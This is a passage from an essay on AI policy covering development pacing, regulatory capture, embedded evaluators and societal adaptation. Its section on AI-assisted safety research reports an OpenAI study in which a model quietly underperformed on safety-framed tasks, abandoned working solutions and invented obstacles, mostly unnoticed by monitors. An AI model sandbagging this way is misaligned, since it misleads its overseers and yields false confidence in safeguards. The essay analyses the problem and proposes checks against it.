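Two or three days is about 5–7% of the six-week delay. The delay does almost nothing to slow the field because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, so the delayed run can start with better methods, and other developers can carry on in the meantime. The delay may still be worth more than two or three days, because Anthropic intends to use it to improve the security and alignment of one particular model.

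A compulsory wait between models differs from a single delay because it applies to every new generation. Suppose, in the example above, that each doubling is one generation of models. The first eight take about 25 months, and a single six-week delay would extend that to 26.5 months at most. A three-month wait before each new generation could help with the next would add at most 21 months, bringing the total to 46, close to the 48 that steady doublings would take. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait. But the wait would also stop the doublings from shrinking toward nothing, because each generation would take at least three months however good the models became.

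A speed limit on AI progress requires a way to measure that progress, and no measure is ready. OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is simple and hard to dispute, but it covers only the first stage of training and would miss later gains from reinforcement learning. Benchmark indexes cover the finished model, but they stop distinguishing between models once scores near the maximum. A regulator would probably need several measures, and access to unreleased models to apply them.

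A slowdown would presumably delay some medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It would also need the cooperation of people who have so far refused it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the September proposal, while Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips, a combination that Chinese officials understandably find unattractive. The US and China have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

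American companies face fewer obstacles to coordinating with each other. Competitors who agree to hold back their products would normally risk an antitrust case, but Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that the voluntary White House accord has given these companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards.

### Is pacing regulatory capture?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable. A slowdown imposed today would preserve the lead of the two American companies that dominate frontier AI. Audits and risk reports also cost a startup more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic. When Anthropic published its proposals, it was preparing what could be the largest stock offering in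 history.

But parts of the plan don't fit this reading well. Companies that capture a regulator usually want a single weak national rule and protection from lawsuits. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that federal law should let states go further in most areas and that complying with it should not shield a developer from liability. Opponents of the plan have interests too, including Nvidia, which sells AI chips and whose chief executive rejected the slowdown.

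How a law would be written matters more than the motive. Limits that apply only to the most capable models would restrict the leading developers but not small firms, whereas an expensive license for every developer would protect the incumbents. An agency that can read developers' internal data is also harder to capture than one that depends on what they choose to publish.

Mowshowitz instead worries that the proposals are too weak. A developer can satisfy the law with a risk assessment that contains very little useful information. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing would change little.

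### Faster institutions

If AI development does not slow down, institutions have to respond faster. They can save the most time by having legal powers in place before they need them. Passing a law can take years, but a regulator that already has the power to inspect a model or restrict its release, as the European Commission now does, can in principle act within weeks. In the example where doubling times shrink, the fifth doubling takes about two and a half months, which is too short to pass a new law but may be long enough to issue an order under existing powers.

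Acting quickly leaves less time for deliberation. An official who can stop a product in a week can also stop one by mistake or for political reasons, and the White House's hold on GPT-5.6 in June showed how awkward such a power is without a standard for using it. It makes sense for emergency orders to expire after a few months unless the regulator publishes its reasons and an independent reviewer confirms them. Legislators would have to grant these powers before an emergency, when the case for them looks weakest.

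A regulator that learns about a model months late can do little with its powers, which is the argument for putting evaluators inside the laboratories. They can also check a company's public claims. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the public version understated how much the company was accelerating. Outsiders could not have established this from published benchmarks.

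The investigation took 77 days, which would just fit into a 90-day wait between models, but not into a 60-day wait or Anthropic's 14-day one. Evaluators permanently on site could start earlier and work faster. OpenAI has also agreed to admit some, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

The redactions come from the same problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is fair, but it doesn't apply to showing the evidence to a government that can keep it confidential. The journalist Kelsey Piper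 has suggested that Congress subpoena it.

A developer that dislikes its evaluators can currently stop inviting them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that access depends on company policy, which leaves evaluators far less independent than bank examiners. A legal right of access would fix that, but there would still be too few people qualified to use it, since four researchers cannot cover every laboratory.

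### Can AI do the safety work?

One way to address the shortage is to have AI do more of the safety research. If AI doubles the pace of work on capabilities, it might also double the pace of work on alignment and monitoring, and safety research would keep up without anyone having to slow down. Much of the industry's optimism depends on an expectation like this.

AI agents may help safety research less than capabilities research. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents do best on tasks whose success is easy to verify. Capabilities researchers can usually check whether a score went up, but safety researchers may need to answer questions that no score can settle, such as whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has never occurred.

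OpenAI's November 2026 study of covert underperformance gives a more disturbing reason. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. On the matched coding tasks mentioned earlier, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

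The model did less without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching a model to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If a model were openly three-eighths worse at safety work, its developer could give it more time or use a different model. Hidden underperformance is worse because the developer doesn't know to correct for it, and may conclude that a promising idea has failed when the model only stopped trying. If the same thing happened in tests of a safeguard, finding no problems would be very little evidence that the safeguard works. The study covers one model and one set of tasks, and the association between underperformance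 and ethical doubts does not establish that the model planned to undermine its developers. But the study does show that a developer cannot assume a model will put equal effort into both kinds of research.

Laboratories can reduce the danger by routinely running some safety tasks under a neutral description and comparing the results, as OpenAI did to measure the gap. They can also include problems that people have already solved, and have a model from another developer repeat important work. These checks take some of the time that AI was supposed to save. They also depend on developers giving safety teams enough computing power, and on people who still understand the research well enough to notice a bad excuse. Where people cannot check the work, AI-assisted safety research may only produce false confidence more quickly.

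### Adapting to what gets through

Some dangerous capabilities will probably spread whatever developers do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines how society can reduce the harm from a capability once a given number of people have it. The paper sorts the measures by the stage at which they interrupt harm. Avoidance keeps people from using the capability harmfully, defense keeps a harmful use from doing its initial damage, and a remedy limits the consequences of damage already done.

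For AI-assisted hacking, a credible threat of prosecution is avoidance, repairing a program or filtering traffic is defense, and restoring a hospital's records from a backup is remedy. During the PHP emergency, most of the measures that helped were defenses. The framework also applies to slower dangers, such as loss of control to AI decision-makers, which is one of Bernardi and colleagues' examples. A benefits agency could reserve certain decisions for people (avoidance), let its AI take only reversible actions (defense), and keep enough trained caseworkers to take over again (remedy).

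Unlike pacing, adaptation does not require rivals to agree. A power company can improve its backups without China's agreement, and those backups work even when the threat comes from an open-weight model or a developer that ignores every rule. Such measures often help with other dangers too. Mowshowitz reports that when advances in breaking encryption caused alarm in late 2026, the US government and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Researchers had already spent many years developing these methods to resist quantum computers, so institutions could start installing them at once.

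Adapting to AI is slow because millions of organizations have to install defenses, and attackers can look for the ones that have done nothing. Slowing AI development would need the agreement of a few developers and governments. The costs of adapting fall on hospitals, schools and small businesses that had no say in whether to build the technology. Governments can shift some of this burden by paying for repairs to widely used software, or by making developers liable for damage they could reasonably have prevented.

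Adaptation also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response and carries it out. If the cycle takes a year and AI capabilities double every three months, each response will take effect after the capabilities it was designed for have doubled four times. AI can shorten parts of the cycle, such as finding and repairing flaws, but it can do little to speed up replacing a factory's control system or training a nurse.

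Remedies also require somebody who is still able to apply them. A country can compensate the victims of a data theft or rebuild a damaged grid, but it cannot restore human decision-making if nobody has kept the necessary skills and authority, and no remedy exists for human extinction. Avoidance and defense have to work the first time against such dangers, so preparing them must take no longer than the warning time the trend still allows.
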